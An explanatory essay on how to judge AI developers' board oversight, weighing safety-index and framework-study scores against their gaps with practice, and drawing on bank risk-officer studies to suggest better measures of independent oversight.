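Readers can learn little about boards from the index's governance grade, because one of its four indicators concerns the company's legal structure and the other three concern whistleblowing. The reviewers graded safety frameworks separately, and their comments on those are more useful for judging a board. They noted that OpenAI's leadership can override its Safety Advisory Group and that Meta's framework gives the board no power over deployment. They could not tell which internal body at Google DeepMind could stop a deployment without the executives' agreement.

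### Why a good score is weak evidence

A framework gets credit for describing a committee, even if the committee's members approve every request without reading it. Naver received the same 90% as OpenAI because its framework gives final decisions to the board or its risk management committee. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they measured whether a commitment existed, not whether it was well designed or kept. For example, they point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, a document describing a model and its test results, although it had committed to sharing such results.

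Scores based on company documents can also be too low. Google DeepMind got no credit for a board committee, although its parent, Alphabet, had agreed in 2025 to create a risk and compliance committee. A company may also promise less than it does, to limit its legal exposure under SB 53, and its score would then fall even if its practice stayed the same.

The two ratings differ on whistleblowing because they are based on different documents. The framework study gave xAI 75% for encouraging staff to speak up and OpenAI 25%. The index's assessment of whistleblowing policies gave xAI 1 out of 10 and OpenAI 5.4. OpenAI's policy is a separate document that the framework study didn't assess, while xAI had promised protection in its framework but never published a full policy.

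The index does try to look beyond documents. Its reviewers found that the whistleblowing records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba did not match their policies. Meta was the clearest example, having enforced an agreement that barred a former employee from criticising it. The previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), also reported a persistent gap between companies' published governance and their practice.

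The Future of Life Institute's 2026 index relies on what companies disclose. The institute says it can't verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. Google's score of 5.6 for its whistleblowing policy came largely from the company's own survey answers. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face and before OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers.

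Ratings are most useful for deciding what to ask. If a framework doesn't mention a board committee, an investor can ask whether one exists and what it can stop. If the framework describes a powerful committee, the investor should ask for an example of a decision the committee changed.

### Evidence from banks

Banking allows a more direct test of whether independent oversight reduces risk, because banks' losses are public. Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli ran such a test in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), a study of large American bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks). They used public filings to build an index of how strong and independent each company's risk management was. The index covered whether the company had a chief risk officer, how that officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how active and experienced the board's risk committee was.

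The study compared the index with tail risk, measured by how far a company's shares fell on its worst trading days of the year. Companies with stronger risk management before the 2008 financial crisis had lower tail risk and fewer bad loans during it. Between 1995 and 2010, a higher index in one year was also associated with lower tail risk in the next.

This is better evidence than a rating of written policies, partly because the index includes pay and seniority. Making the risk officer one of the company's best-paid executives costs money and gives that person more standing in disagreements, while adding a sentence about independence to a policy costs nothing.

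The study doesn't prove that risk officers caused the difference. A cautious bank might both hire a powerful risk officer and avoid risky loans. Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself over time, which controls for permanent differences between banks. But a new chief executive could promote the risk officer and cut risky lending in the same year.

Reporting lines may matter as well. *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) found that banks did better in the crisis if the chief risk officer reported to the board instead of the chief executive. Standard measures of good governance, such as the share of independent directors, mostly did not predict better results. The study has the same difficulty establishing cause and effect, but it supports letting the head of internal audit or risk report directly to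 the safety committee.

Few AI companies' frameworks provide for a comparable risk officer. Eight of the twelve scored zero for an executive risk officer, and only Anthropic's scored above 25%.

Nobody can yet repeat the bank studies with frontier developers, because there are too few developers and no agreed measure of their losses. The number of incidents would be a poor substitute, since a company that searches harder finds more. Anthropic, for example, found its fourth break-in only because it looked again.

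A board could instead track the share of serious incidents that the company discovered before an outsider reported them, and how long each discovery took. The Hugging Face attack would count against OpenAI on the first measure, and the Medicare breach on the second. Better monitoring would improve both numbers, and managers couldn't improve them by searching less.
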